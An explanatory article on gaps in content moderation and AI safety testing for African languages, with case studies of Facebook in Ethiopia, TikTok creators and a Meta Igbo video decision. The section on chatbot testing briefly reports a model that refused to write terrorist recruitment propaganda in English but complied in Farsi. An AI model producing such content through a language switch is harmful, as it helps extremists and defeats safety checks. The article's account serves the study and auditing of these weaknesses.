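# Content moderation, AI safety testing and research capacity in African languages

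## How platforms and AI developers monitor a language

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts an online platform keeps, restricts or removes. In AI safety testing, the nearest equivalent for chatbots, developers and outside evaluators check whether a model gives harmful answers. "Trust and safety" is companies' name for the staff, rules and tools they use to find and act on harmful use of a service. In English, a company can easily hire reviewers, train its software on enormous amounts of text and expect outside researchers to look for its mistakes. In most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, both the company and anyone who wants to check its work have few potential reviewers, little text and few researchers to draw on.

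### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or labelled data for building and testing AI, however many people speak it. Labelled data are examples that a person has sorted, such as posts marked hateful or not hateful. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) applies the term to Kiswahili (Swahili), which has about 80 million speakers, and to the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb, which have about 100 million.

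Text in African languages is scarce on the web. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the African research network Masakhane, counted 53 African languages among the 341 with an active Wikipedia. Together, those 53 hold less than 5% of all articles. In FineWeb2, a huge collection of non-English web pages for training language models, African languages make up less than 0.5% of documents, while Russian alone makes up about 13%.

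Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed definition. In some papers it meant a lack of data, in others a lack of software, money or political standing, and in others a lack of people, whether native speakers, linguists or researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. The lack of people matters most for monitoring, because a language can have tens of millions of speakers but almost nobody who can audit a classifier in it.

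*Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects to the term "low-resourced", which authors have applied even to Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. It argues that resources already exist for a language with millions of speakers and somebody only has to collect them. That seems right about Kiswahili, but it leaves open who would pay for the work. Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023) calls this a free-rider problem, in which every company would benefit from better public data in a language, so no single company has much reason to fund it.

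### The path of a post

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, is the fullest company account of what happens to a post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a similar process.

**Language identification.** Software identifies the language of a post, and the result determines which tools and reviewers handle it, so an error affects every later step. Identification is harder for languages with little text to train the software on. In results that Azime and colleagues reproduce, three general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025 correctly identified the language of 63 to 80% of African-language texts, compared with 94 to 98% for western, northern and southern Europe. Platforms run their own identification software, so these figures show how hard the task is, not any platform's error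 rate.

A classifier is a model that sorts text, images or video into categories such as hateful and not hateful. TikTok runs its classifiers on a post's keywords, images, title, description and audio before the post appears. If they find nothing, the post goes up. If they find a clear violation with high confidence, the system removes it, and doubtful cases go to moderators. Companies used to train a separate classifier for each language and each type of harm. Nicholas and Bhatia describe how many had moved by 2023 to multilingual models, which handle smaller languages largely through statistical links to English. They give the example of the Basque word *uso*, which means "dove" but is also a homophobic insult. A model that carries over the English association with peace could miss the insult.

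**Routing.** Human reviewers cannot look at everything, so platforms rank the posts that classifiers pass on. Meta ranks them by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. If a classifier that is weak in the language estimates that likelihood, a hateful post may start near the back of the queue. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, posts that need context go to reviewers with the right subject and language expertise, who can escalate them to specialists. At-scale review is the routine human review of large queues, and a language is unsupported if a platform has no at-scale reviewers for it. When Meta recognises that a post is in an unsupported language, it sends the post to language-agnostic review, in which moderators who do not speak the language rely on machine translation. Igbo was one of Meta's unsupported languages in 2024, according to the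 Oversight Board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa*.

**Human review.** Moderators review posts that the classifier cannot judge confidently, posts that users report and, on TikTok, videos that have become very popular. Meta says it has over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages, and TikTok moderates in more than 70. Meta also uses every decision its reviewers make as training data. If a language has no reviewers of its own, the classifier gets either no new examples or examples from people working through a translation, so it has little chance to improve in that language.

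**Appeal.** A user who disagrees with a removal can appeal, and on TikTok a moderator decides the appeal. Appeals work well for correcting hasty decisions but poorly when moderators don't know the language, since a second moderator who cannot understand the post may well repeat the first one's mistake.

### The matching steps for a chatbot

A chatbot produces its answers when users ask for them, so the developer has to do more of the work in advance. The developer first gives the model safety training, using harmful requests paired with acceptable replies, until the model declines most such requests. The model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines. Many developers also add a guard model, a classifier that checks prompts or answers against safety rules and can block them. Like a platform's classifier, a guard model needs labelled examples.

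Before a model is released, staff and outside experts try to provoke harmful answers from it (red-teaming) and test it on fixed lists of harmful prompts. Nicholas and Bhatia recount an early case in which OpenAI's testers asked a model for terrorist recruitment propaganda. It refused in English but complied in Farsi, which the testers discovered only because one of them tried Farsi. For smaller languages, developers often translate English test prompts by machine, and Azime and colleagues warn that poor translation leaves safety problems undiscovered. Paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge that is weak in a language such as Hausa will grade answers in that language poorly.

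After releasing a model, the developer can run classifiers over conversations, collect user complaints and investigate suspicious accounts. Outsiders have more difficulty finding harmful content in these conversations than on a social network. Anyone can come across a hateful public post, but a dangerous answer in a private chat usually reaches one person, who may have no way of knowing that it is wrong.

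### Precision, recall and F1

Take 1,000 posts in one language, 100 of them hateful. A classifier flags 50 posts, and 40 of the 50 are hateful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 40/50, or 80%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 40/100, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.40) / (0.80 + 0.40) ≈ 0.53

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, so poor recall lowers the score even when precision is high. The 10 harmless posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 60 hateful posts it missed are false negatives.

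Platforms more often publish the proactive removal rate, which is the share of removed posts that the platform found before any user reported them. Suppose the classifier finds 40 of 100 hateful posts, and moderators remove those 40 and then four more that users report. The proactive removal rate is 40/44, or 91%, although 56 hateful posts are still up. In 2023 Meta's *How technology detects violations* gave a figure of more than 90% for most types of violation. Even an accurate figure doesn't show how many violating posts the platform missed, because the calculation includes only removed posts.

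In the extreme case, a classifier does not work in a language at all and flags nothing. In *From Detection to Counterspeech*, a study of moderation in Ethiopia, Chala (2026) points out that these zeros look the same in aggregate statistics as an absence of harmful posts.

Measuring recall also takes much more work than measuring precision. To check precision in the example, a speaker of the language reads the 50 flagged posts. To check recall, someone has to search the other 950 for hateful posts the classifier missed. In practice, hate speech is usually rarer than one post in ten. If it were one in 1,000, a speaker would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen posts to collect 100 hateful ones.

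### Oversight and the expertise it needs

Oversight means detecting a system's failures, confirming them and getting them corrected, whether the company does this or outsiders do.

Detection takes knowledge of the language and the local setting, but no technical training. A user, journalist or moderator can do it by recognising, for example, a slur or a false medical claim.

Confirming a failure means establishing that it is real and finding out whether it is isolated or part of a pattern. Speakers of the language have to label examples consistently, and someone has to design the sample and calculate the error rates. Both need access to the system or its outputs. People who speak the language and know the statistics are probably the scarcest.

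Only the company that controls a system can correct it by retraining the model, changing the routing or hiring reviewers. It may need local linguists to tell it what to change. Outsiders need a way to make the company act, such as a regulator, a court, bad publicity or an appeals body whose rulings the company has agreed to follow.

Expertise can exist without reaching this last stage. Elswah and colleagues describe NLP researchers in the Global South who collect dialect data, enlist students and friends to label it, and publish the results, but feel that technology companies ignore them. The obstacle in such cases is access to the companies, which training more researchers would not provide.

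### How many African languages AI covers

*The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the documentation of 20 language models: six large general-purpose ones, eight smaller and mostly older ones, and six built for African languages. It found any support for only 42 of more than 2,000 African languages, which is the most quoted figure on coverage. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were supported by every one of the smaller multilingual models.

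The number of African languages that AI models support depends heavily on which models are counted. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, PaLM 2 and DeepSeek came without clear documentation of their languages, so the count rests mostly on small models such as mBERT (6 African languages out of 104) and the translation model NLLB-200 (38 out of 200). *The African Languages Lab* (2025) credits two other models, SERENGETI and Cheetah, with about 517 African languages. Models can also perform poorly in languages they support. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading models of the time were strong in the most common African languages but uneven in the rest.

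Azime and colleagues asked which languages are ready to be included in safety tests, a more useful question for safety work. They looked at web text, translation quality, number of speakers and whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy. They rated 15 languages "fully ready", 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging", and concluded that all the others still lack the foundations for inclusion. Malagasy, one of the four best-supported languages in the count by Hussen and colleagues, is rated only "emerging". A "fully ready" rating means that researchers could build a good test in that language, not that any chatbot has passed one.

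The figure of 42 counts languages covered by language models, not by moderation systems, though writers often treat the two as the same. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, cites the survey and concludes that more than 98% of African languages are "essentially invisible to the moderation systems". But Hussen and colleagues, who conducted the survey, did not examine any moderation systems. There is some overlap, since Meta has said that XLM-R, one of the surveyed models, can detect harmful content in over 100 languages. However, a platform can train a classifier or employ human reviewers for a language that no surveyed model lists, and it can neglect a language that they all list. The number of languages covered by moderation may therefore be lower or higher than 42. Chamisa reports that TikTok declined to say which African languages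 its AI tools cover.

### The claim and what would count against it

The claim at issue is that oversight of deployed AI is structurally weaker where monitoring expertise is scarce. "Structurally" here means that the weakness comes from the shortage itself, recurs across companies and products, and would remain after any one error was fixed. A list of bad failures in African languages cannot establish this, because platforms fail in English too. Counting failures does not help much either, because when few people are looking, a low count may only mean that failures went unnoticed.

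The claim would be weaker if people found, confirmed and fixed failures about as quickly as in English in a language with few reviewers and researchers. It would also be weaker if failures stayed uncorrected as long in a well-staffed language as in a poorly staffed one, which would point to company priorities or weak law as the cause. Cases in which capable local experts reported a problem and the company ignored them would also count against the claim, since the expertise was available.

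The most direct challenge would be software that makes local expertise unnecessary. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced systems covering languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. If the systems' recall in Hausa or Igbo came close to their recall in English, much of the argument from scarcity would no longer hold, but the announcement names no languages and gives no results by language. Because people online are concentrated in the larger languages, a system could cover the languages of 98% of them and still leave out most African languages. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), restated the figure as 98% of the languages people speak online, which would be a far larger achievement. It also asked Meta to publish its test results and accept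 independent oversight.

Independent evaluation could settle the question for each language. In such an evaluation, the evaluator, not the developer or a partner, chooses the model, the measures and what to publish. Meta tests its systems before deployment by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but it is unclear what it would compare them with in a language for which it has no experienced reviewers.

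## Facebook and TikTok in Ethiopia

Outsiders rarely learn how well a platform can moderate an African language. Facebook in Ethiopia is an exception because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents in 2021 that described the company's capacity there before and during a civil war. From November 2020 to November 2022, the federal government fought forces loyal to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which governed the northern region of Tigray. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) is the fullest account of Facebook's part in the violence, and cites an estimate of up to 600,000 civilian deaths. Amnesty is not neutral, since it supports a lawsuit against Meta and employs one of the people suing.

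*An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, by Meta executives Ndegwa and Smith (2021), reports that less than 10% of the population used Facebook. The platform's influence went well beyond its users, and a post could endanger someone who had never opened an account. Ethiopian media barely covered the areas at war, according to experts who briefed the Oversight Board, so people turned to Facebook for news of the conflict.

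### What Facebook could moderate during the war

Ethiopians speak about 85 languages. Three were central to the war: Amharic, the federal government's working language; Oromo (also called Afan Oromo), which has more than 40 million speakers; and Tigrinya, the language of Tigray.

In June 2020, a few months before the fighting began, Facebook employees reviewed the data they used to spot harmful content and found "significant gaps" in the countries most at risk, including Ethiopia. Other documents from that year show that the company had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia and that its automatic removal system could not read the local script. According to Media Matters, an internal audit found no automated detection of hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. Rest of World reports that the company also acknowledged internally that it had too little moderation capacity in Amharic. Language barriers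 kept Ethiopian users from reporting posts, so the company could not rely on user reports to make up for the missing software.

Facebook put Amharic and Oromo on a list of languages for which it would expand automated systems in the first half of 2021, when the war was already under way. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don't match demographic realities* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether Tigrinya was also a priority. In November 2021 Ndegwa and Smith announced that Facebook could automatically detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, and that people could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali.

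| Language | Automated hate speech detection | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | None in 2020; in use by July 2021 | Available, but insufficient in 2020 |
| Oromo | None in 2020; announced by November 2021 | Announced by November 2021 |
| Tigrinya | None announced by November 2021 | Announced by November 2021 |

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says instead that Ethiopia still had no hate speech classifier in late 2021. Meta's account seems to be right for Amharic, at least, because in July 2021 an Amharic classifier flagged a post that later became an Oversight Board case. Ndegwa and Smith gave no precision or recall for either language, so their account doesn't show how well the classifiers worked.

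Meta reported that between May and October 2021 it acted on more than 92,000 items in Ethiopia for hate speech, and that it found about 98% of them before any user reported them. That leaves only about 1,800 items that came from user reports. Facebook's own staff had written that Ethiopians were having trouble reporting posts. Because fewer user reports raise the share of items that Meta finds first, the 98% may partly reflect a reporting system that did not work.

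The human reviewers worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor that labelled data for AI companies and had never moderated content before it took on the work in 2019. Amnesty International, citing an article on the website Just Security, puts the number covering Ethiopia at around 25. If a tenth of Ethiopia's 117 million people used Facebook, that was one moderator for every 470,000 users. Moderators who later sued Meta and Sama over their treatment said they had 50 to 55 seconds to review each item.

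Facebook's moderators recognized new insults that its software did not detect, but the company was slow to use their knowledge. "Junta" and "daytime hyena" became insults for Tigrayans in general after Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed used them. A former moderator, whom Amnesty International calls Taye, said that when he and his colleagues noticed a new term of this kind, they told quality analysts, who told specialists in Ireland, and an answer could take months.

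A 2021 document rated the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and scored Facebook's capacity to respond to violent and inciting content there at zero out of three. CNN found that Facebook had placed Ethiopia in its highest tier of countries at risk of conflict, and that employees were warning managers about hate speech there. The UN's commission of human rights experts on Ethiopia later found indications that Facebook had acted too slowly, had too few staff and covered too few languages.

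In 2022, Global Witness, a campaign group, and Foxglove, a legal group that supports the lawsuit against Meta, wrote 12 advertisements that called for the murder of Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people. PBS reported that Facebook approved them. This independent test was too small to yield an error rate, and it covered only the review of paid content, which may differ from the review of ordinary posts. But the advertisements were meant to be easy to catch, and Meta had described its efforts in Ethiopia as "industry-leading" seven months earlier.

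### Failures that language skills would not have prevented

Harmful content sometimes stayed up even after people who understood it had identified the problem. In March 2021 a Facebook team concluded that a network of accounts aligned with the Fano, an Amhara militia, was coordinating calls for violence, recruiting and raising funds, and recommended removing it. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that every one of the accounts was still active months later. Facebook did not answer the newspaper's questions.

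The Oversight Board's case followed a similar course. The July 2021 post accused Tigrayan civilians of helping the TPLF to kill and rape people in the town of Raya Kobo, and it ended with a vow to win freedom "through struggle". The classifier flagged the post, an Amharic-speaking moderator removed it, and a second upheld the removal on appeal. Meta then decided that both moderators had been wrong and restored the post. The Board found that the post broke the rule against inciting violence, so the classifier had flagged it correctly and the moderators had been right to remove it.

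Meta also left up a July 2021 post in which the prime minister called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer". The post was still up in October 2023, with more than 8,000 shares. Meta removed another of his posts, which urged citizens to "bury" the Tigrayan forces, so it was able to act against him. These decisions appear to result from company policy and priorities, and more Amharic speakers in Nairobi would probably not have changed them.

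### The posts about Professor Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. His son is Abrham Meareg; Ethiopians take their father's first name as their second. Meareg and Tekle's *Constitutional Petition* (2022), which Abrham and the human rights worker Fisseha Tekle filed in Kenya, gives the most detailed chronology.

On 9 October 2021 a Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with 50,000 followers, posted the professor's photograph. The caption identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of hiding at the university and committing abuses. One commenter asked why nobody had "sucked his blood". The next day the page accused him of embezzlement and of helping the TPLF to massacre people, and it named the small neighbourhood where he had his house. The professor went to the police on 11 October to ask whether they were looking for him.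 They said no, and he went back to his normal life.

Abrham saw the first post on 14 October and reported both posts several times with Facebook's reporting tool. Some of Meta's "trusted partners", local organisations with a special channel for flagging dangerous content, also raised the posts that month, through the channel and in two video meetings. Meta agreed only to monitor the posts. One partner told Business Insider anonymously that Meta's staff said they were not "arbiters of the truth".

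On 3 November armed men followed the professor home and shot him outside his gate. They stopped anyone from helping him, and he died in the street after seven hours.

Meta answered Abrham on 11 November, 28 days after his first report and eight days after the killing. It said that the first post broke its rules and had been removed, but when Abrham checked, the post was still there. In March 2022 he asked Meta to take down the whole page. Meta replied two hours later that the page broke no rules and that he could block it if it offended him. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta sued for £2bn over Ethiopia hate speech revealed by Bureau* (2022) reported that one of the posts had come down after the killing and that another was still up in December 2022.

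Six days after the killing, Ndegwa and Smith announced that Facebook would remove claims that named people as spies, traitors or informants. The posts about the professor closely fit that description. Ndegwa and Smith did not say when the rule took effect, so it is unclear whether it was in force in October. Either way, Meta concluded in November that the first post had broken its rules.

### Moderation failure and amplification

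The failure to moderate these posts is fairly well documented. Amnesty International reproduces a screenshot of the first one, and the trusted partners' account supports Abrham's main point, that people warned Meta before the killing. The exact dates of his reports and Meta's replies come from his own account, though Meta has logs that could confirm or refute them.

It is much harder to establish whether the posts caused the killing. Abrham was not there, but neighbours told him that the attackers kept referring to the Facebook post, which is evidence, though second-hand. The attackers also called his father a "junta", a word that appears in the comments, but by then people commonly used it for Tigrayans. It is also unclear whether a quick removal would have saved his father. Abrham's first report came 20 days before the attack, so Meta had time to act, but the accusations had already been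 public for five days.

Facebook is separately accused of amplifying hateful posts, meaning that its recommendation system showed them to more people than would otherwise have seen them. Since 2018 Facebook has ranked posts partly by a measure it calls "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which predicts how many comments, reshares and reactions a post will get. Abrham and Tekle argue that hateful posts score well on such a measure because they provoke people. The leaked documents give this some support. In 2019 an employee wrote that rule-breaking posts were more likely to go viral than harmless ones. In 2020 another employee recorded Mark Zuckerberg's view of proposed changes to slow the spread of harmful posts: "We wouldn't launch if there were material trade-offs with MSI". The same document included plans for temporary experiments with such changes in Ethiopia.

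This describes how the system worked in general, but there is little public evidence that it amplified the posts about the professor. The first post had 11 shares, 135 likes and 40 comments when the petitioners recorded them, which is modest for a page with 50,000 followers. Only Meta can tell how many people saw it because of the ranking and how many because they followed the page.

Reducing amplification also depends less on scarce expertise than moderation does, because a company can limit the reach of posts without understanding them. Ndegwa and Smith described one such measure, in which Facebook was reducing the distribution of content that had passed through a chain of two or more people. This works equally well in Tigrinya and English. Abrham and Tekle say that Facebook introduced a set of emergency measures within hours of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but did not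 use all of them in Ethiopia, where far more people were dying. If they are right, a shortage of Tigrinya speakers does not explain the difference.

### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham, Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that brings constitutional cases, sued Meta in the High Court in Nairobi in December 2022. Tekle lives in Kenya and had researched abuses in Ethiopia for Amnesty International. Between May 2020 and February 2021, more than 30 hateful posts targeted him, calling him a TPLF agent and, in some cases, urging action against him. He told Amnesty that when he reported posts, Facebook either did not answer or took a long time to reply that the posts broke no rules.

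The petitioners sued in Kenya because moderators in Nairobi handled Ethiopian posts, so they argue that the decisions to leave the posts up were made there. They want the court to declare that Meta violated rights under the Kenyan constitution, including the rights to life, dignity and equality, and they ask for an apology and two funds for victims. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) puts the funds at about $2 billion for harm from ordinary posts and $400 million for harm from sponsored ones.

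Other demands would change how Facebook works in every country whose posts Nairobi moderated:

- Within 14 days of judgment, Meta would have to stop recommending hateful and inciting posts, and demote them wherever they appear.
- Within 30 days, it would have to prove that it had hired enough moderators who speak the local languages, with fair working conditions.
- Within 60 days, it would have to train its software to catch such posts in all the local languages and translate its rules into each of them.

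The last demand looks unachievable in that time. Ethiopia alone has about 85 languages, and according to Haugen, Facebook could need a year to build even a minimal moderation system for a new language. Hiring is more realistic for Amharic or Oromo, which have tens of millions of speakers. The petitioners do not quantify "adequate".

So far, Meta has disputed where the case should be heard. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events happened in Ethiopia, and that the Kenyan constitution does not apply abroad. It added that its contractor in Kenya had stopped moderating for it in March 2023, and that users agree in its terms of service to bring disputes in California. The petitioners replied that they were suing over violations of rights, not over a contract, and that the moderators were still in Nairobi when the harm occurred.

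On 3 April 2025, Judge L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya refused to strike out *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*. He held that the court has jurisdiction over decisions by moderators in Kenya that may affect human rights elsewhere. He also found the issues important enough for a bench of at least three judges, whom the Chief Justice would have to appoint. The petitioners presented the ruling as a clear victory on jurisdiction, and it largely was. But the judge also listed the court's power over digital decisions with effects abroad among the questions for the larger bench, so Meta may be able to argue the point again.

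The judge did not decide whether Meta broke the law, whether its recommendation system amplified hatred or whether the posts led to the professor's death. Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. In April 2025, almost two and a half years after the case began, it was waiting for a bench of judges and there had been no hearing on the facts.

Outside court, Meta has said it disagrees with Amnesty International's findings but cannot comment further because of the lawsuit. In a September 2023 letter, it said it had invested more in automated detection in Ethiopia in 2021, hired more Ethiopians to moderate content and simplified its reporting tools. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, takes no position on the legal claims but says Meta has a history of underinvesting in moderation in Ethiopia.

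### TikTok in 2026

In the 2026 complaints about TikTok, some creators say that the company removes harmless videos, and others say that it leaves up abuse. A system that handles a language badly can easily make both errors, since low precision and low recall often go together.

Adonay Berhane has 5.4 million followers on TikTok, more than any other creator in Ethiopia. On 14 March 2026 he told them that the video they were watching might be his last. TikTok had removed many of his videos for breaking its rules, although he said he had only been talking calmly about life and healing. *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* (Sugebo, 2026), published by the Ethiopian organisation Inform Africa, describes other creators with similar experiences. They blame organised mass reporting, in which many accounts report the same person to trigger automatic penalties. Some believe people sell this as a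 service. Sugebo says these allegations still need verification.

In a reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* (2026), TikTok rejected the article, saying that it offered only "a few anecdotal opinions" as evidence of mass-reporting services. TikTok said that it acts on violations, not the number of reports, and that creators can appeal.

Mass reporting could work even if TikTok's description is accurate. Suppose that TikTok's reviewers and software wrongly find a violation in 2% of harmless videos. Someone who reports one harmless video will almost certainly fail to get it removed, but a group that reports 200 from the same account can expect about four removals, each for a supposed violation. A higher error rate in Amharic or Oromo would make the tactic more effective. This example is hypothetical, and nobody outside TikTok can test it because only the company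 can see who reported which videos and what happened next. The creators can see a sudden run of removals, but they cannot confirm the cause.

In the second case, Boni, a creator who made videos in Oromo, died after months of recurring harassment, according to Global Voices' *Ethiopian TikTok grieves a popular creator* (2026). In one widely shared TikTok video, another creator prompted an elderly man to wish death and a miscarriage on Boni, who was pregnant. TikTok's rules forbid wishing death on a named user, but the video stayed up. Boni, visibly tired, responded on her own account and told her followers that she could not stop such hatred.

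She died by suicide on 29 April 2026. That day she had posted a farewell in Oromo on Facebook and, five minutes later, a video on Facebook and TikTok stating her intention. TikTok removed the video from her account after her death, but copies kept spreading and reached millions of views. The harassment videos also remained available. Both of her posts were still on Facebook when Global Voices published its article, which quotes no reply from either company.

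Global Voices says that neither company's automated systems flagged the posts before she died, but an outsider cannot know that. A system may have flagged them without anyone acting in time, and there may have been too little time for any moderator to act. The article also argues that TikTok's later removal of the video proves its software could have recognised it earlier, but a person may have taken it down. The harassment is stronger evidence against TikTok. It went on for months and broke a clear rule, and Boni had publicly drawn attention to it in the same language TikTok would have needed to review it. The article does not establish that the harassment caused her death.

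### What fact-checkers and local partners could do

Facebook paid for some local expertise. During the war, it worked with AFP Fact Check, part of the French news agency, and PesaCheck, a project of the non-profit Code for Africa, to hire six full-time fact-checkers covering four Ethiopian languages. One fact-checker had to leave the country because of intimidation, according to Media Matters.

Fact-checkers investigated false claims and published corrections. James Okong'o, who did this work at AFP, describes one such claim on the website of the journalism institute Poynter (2025). Amharic posts used manipulated images to claim that Ethiopian troops had seized the Eritrean port of Assab, when tension between the two countries was already high.

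The fact-checkers depended partly on a Facebook tool that suggests posts to check. A journalist in Ethiopia who had followed the tool since 2021 told Okong'o that its suggestions in Amharic and Oromo were mostly rumours or too vague to check, and rarely concerned the war. A fact-checker elsewhere in East Africa described searching Facebook groups by hand. Okong'o's team at AFP spent more than three years asking Meta for better detection in African languages and saw "no real progress". These are the impressions of a few practitioners, not measurements, but Meta was relying on these people to find falsehoods.

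Meta's trusted partners could contact the company directly but had little more success. They had the linguistic and local knowledge that Facebook lacked, but could not make the company act on it. The Network Against Hate Speech, an Ethiopian group that joined the programme in January 2021, said that Meta often failed to answer its messages and left posts up for months after the group had flagged them. Gelila, a pseudonymous partner who spoke to Amnesty International, said that Meta's staff judged posts by standards that had little to do with what was happening in Ethiopia.

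The Oversight Board can make binding decisions on individual Meta posts, but it can only recommend broader changes. In December 2021 it asked Meta to commission an independent assessment of how people had used its platforms to spread hatred in Ethiopia, and whether its language capabilities there were adequate. Meta replied that it would "assess the feasibility". As of October 2023, Amnesty International had found no sign that the work had begun.

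In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Reuters' *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reports that Meta also said it would stop scanning proactively for hate speech and review such posts only when users reported them. If Meta applied that change in Ethiopia, it left detection to users, who had found only about 2% of the hate speech it acted on there in 2021.

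## How Meta handled a Nigerian video in Igbo

Meta's software, and then its staff, misidentified the language of a Nigerian video in Igbo, whereas in Ethiopia Facebook at least knew which languages it was struggling with. *Meta's new AI model brings translated content to millions* (African Business, 2022) puts the number of Igbo speakers at about 30 million. The Oversight Board's decision of October 2024 traces how Meta handled the post in unusual detail, because Meta answered all 24 of the Board's questions. But one post is not enough to estimate an error rate, and this one may not be typical, since the Board hears only a small share of the appeals it receives.

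### The video and the reports

In December 2023 a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two frightened men, bleeding heavily, sitting on the ground near a pole and a rope. Several people question them in Igbo, and a bystander kicks one of them. One man gives his name and says, apparently under coercion, that he was beaten for having sex with another man. The user's English caption mocked the men for being caught and called it "funny" because both were married.

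Nigerian law criminalises same-sex relationships. ABC News' *Meta’s Oversight Board says viral video left on Facebook threatened LGBTQ+ people* (2024) reported that more than 30 African countries have such laws, which often lead to illegal arrests. Anyone who recognised the men could therefore have attacked them again or reported them to the police.

The video drew more than 3.6 million views and about 5,000 shares. By February 2024, 92 users had reported it 112 times, mostly for hate speech or incitement to violence. Two moderators reviewed several of the reports and left the video up. One user appealed, and a third moderator also found no violation. The user then appealed to the Board, arguing that Meta would have removed the video if the incident had happened in a Western country. Meta took the video down in May 2024, about five months after it appeared, when the Board had already raised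 the case.

### How Meta misidentified the language

All the speech in the video is in Igbo, but Meta's software labelled the post as English because the caption was in English. It then sent the post to English-speaking reviewers. Meta requires its reviewers to know English and the language of the market they cover, so one of the three reviewers may have understood some Igbo, but the Board did not establish this.

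Meta made a second mistake during the inquiry when it told the Board that the people in the video were speaking Swahili, an East African language. It later confirmed that they were speaking Igbo. The mistake came too late to affect the moderators' decisions. But Meta had a few Igbo speakers available, and nobody seems to have asked them before Meta answered the Board.

### What Meta does with unsupported languages

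Meta did not support Igbo, so it relied on language-agnostic reviewers, who worked from machine translations, and on its few Igbo speakers, who saw only escalated posts.

The software had labelled this post as English, so it never reached the language-agnostic reviewers. The case shows how easily a post can fail to reach these reviewers, but it isn't evidence of how well they judge Igbo posts.

In its reply to the Oversight Board in December 2024, Meta described the tools it gives these reviewers or is developing for them. These tools translate speech and text, pick out the parts of a long video that need attention, and add notes on slurs, local events and other things an outsider might misread. Meta was also refining a function that suggests which rule a post probably breaks, and why. This could help a reviewer who would otherwise check only one rule, though a wrong suggestion could steer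 the reviewer away from the right rule.

Most of this help depends on good translation. In 2022 African Business reported that existing systems translated Igbo poorly. Machine translation has since improved. Meta said its own had too in its report on the second half of 2024, but gave no figures for Igbo. A crowd questioning two frightened men is also harder to transcribe than clear speech.

### Whether demand for Igbo moderation is low

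Meta told the Board that it did not support Igbo because demand for content moderation in the language was low. The Board did not explain in its decision how Meta measured demand, but most of the obvious ways to measure it depend on being able to recognise Igbo.

Suppose users report 1,000 posts containing Igbo in a month, and 600 have English captions. If the software identifies a post's language from its caption, as it did here, it counts those 600 as English and at most 400 as Igbo. The 112 reports about this video would probably have been counted as demand for English moderation.

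Counting the posts that classifiers flag has a similar weakness, because a classifier that is poor at Igbo will flag few Igbo posts for review. User reports may also fall if people learn that reporting achieves nothing. If low measured demand leaves a language without reviewers, the classifiers get little new training data in that language, which can keep measured demand low.

Meta may still be right. Many Igbo speakers also write in English and may post mostly in it, and some of the 30 million do not use Facebook. In the example above, even the true figure of 1,000 might be small compared with the figures for other languages waiting for reviewers. Meta could check by asking Igbo speakers to identify the languages in a random sample of posts from Nigeria, including those spoken in videos. Neither the Board's decision nor Meta's reply mentions such a count.

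Even an accurate count would not measure severity. Meta considers severity when it decides which posts to review first, but it cited volume as its reason for leaving out Igbo. A language could produce few reports and still include videos that put people's lives at risk. The Oversight Board said that Meta should reassess how it chooses languages, given its human rights commitments. The Board said this in its reasoning rather than in its four formal recommendations, which are the part Meta has committed to answering publicly, and Meta's reply did not address it.

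Meta's explanation also makes this case weaker evidence that scarce expertise causes poor oversight. Meta told the Board that it did not need Igbo reviewers at scale, and did not say that it had tried and failed to hire them. Tens of millions of people speak Igbo, and by Meta's account the shortage of reviewers was the company's choice.

### Errors that had little to do with Igbo

After the Board took up the case, Meta agreed that the post had broken four of its policies:

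- **Coordinating harm:** it exposed the identity of people alleged to belong to an "outing-risk group", which in countries such as Nigeria includes LGBTQIA+ people.
- **Hate speech:** the caption mocked the victims of a hate crime.
- **Bullying and harassment:** the caption mocked the men while their serious injuries were visible.
- **Violent and graphic content:** the caption made a sadistic remark about an act of brutality.

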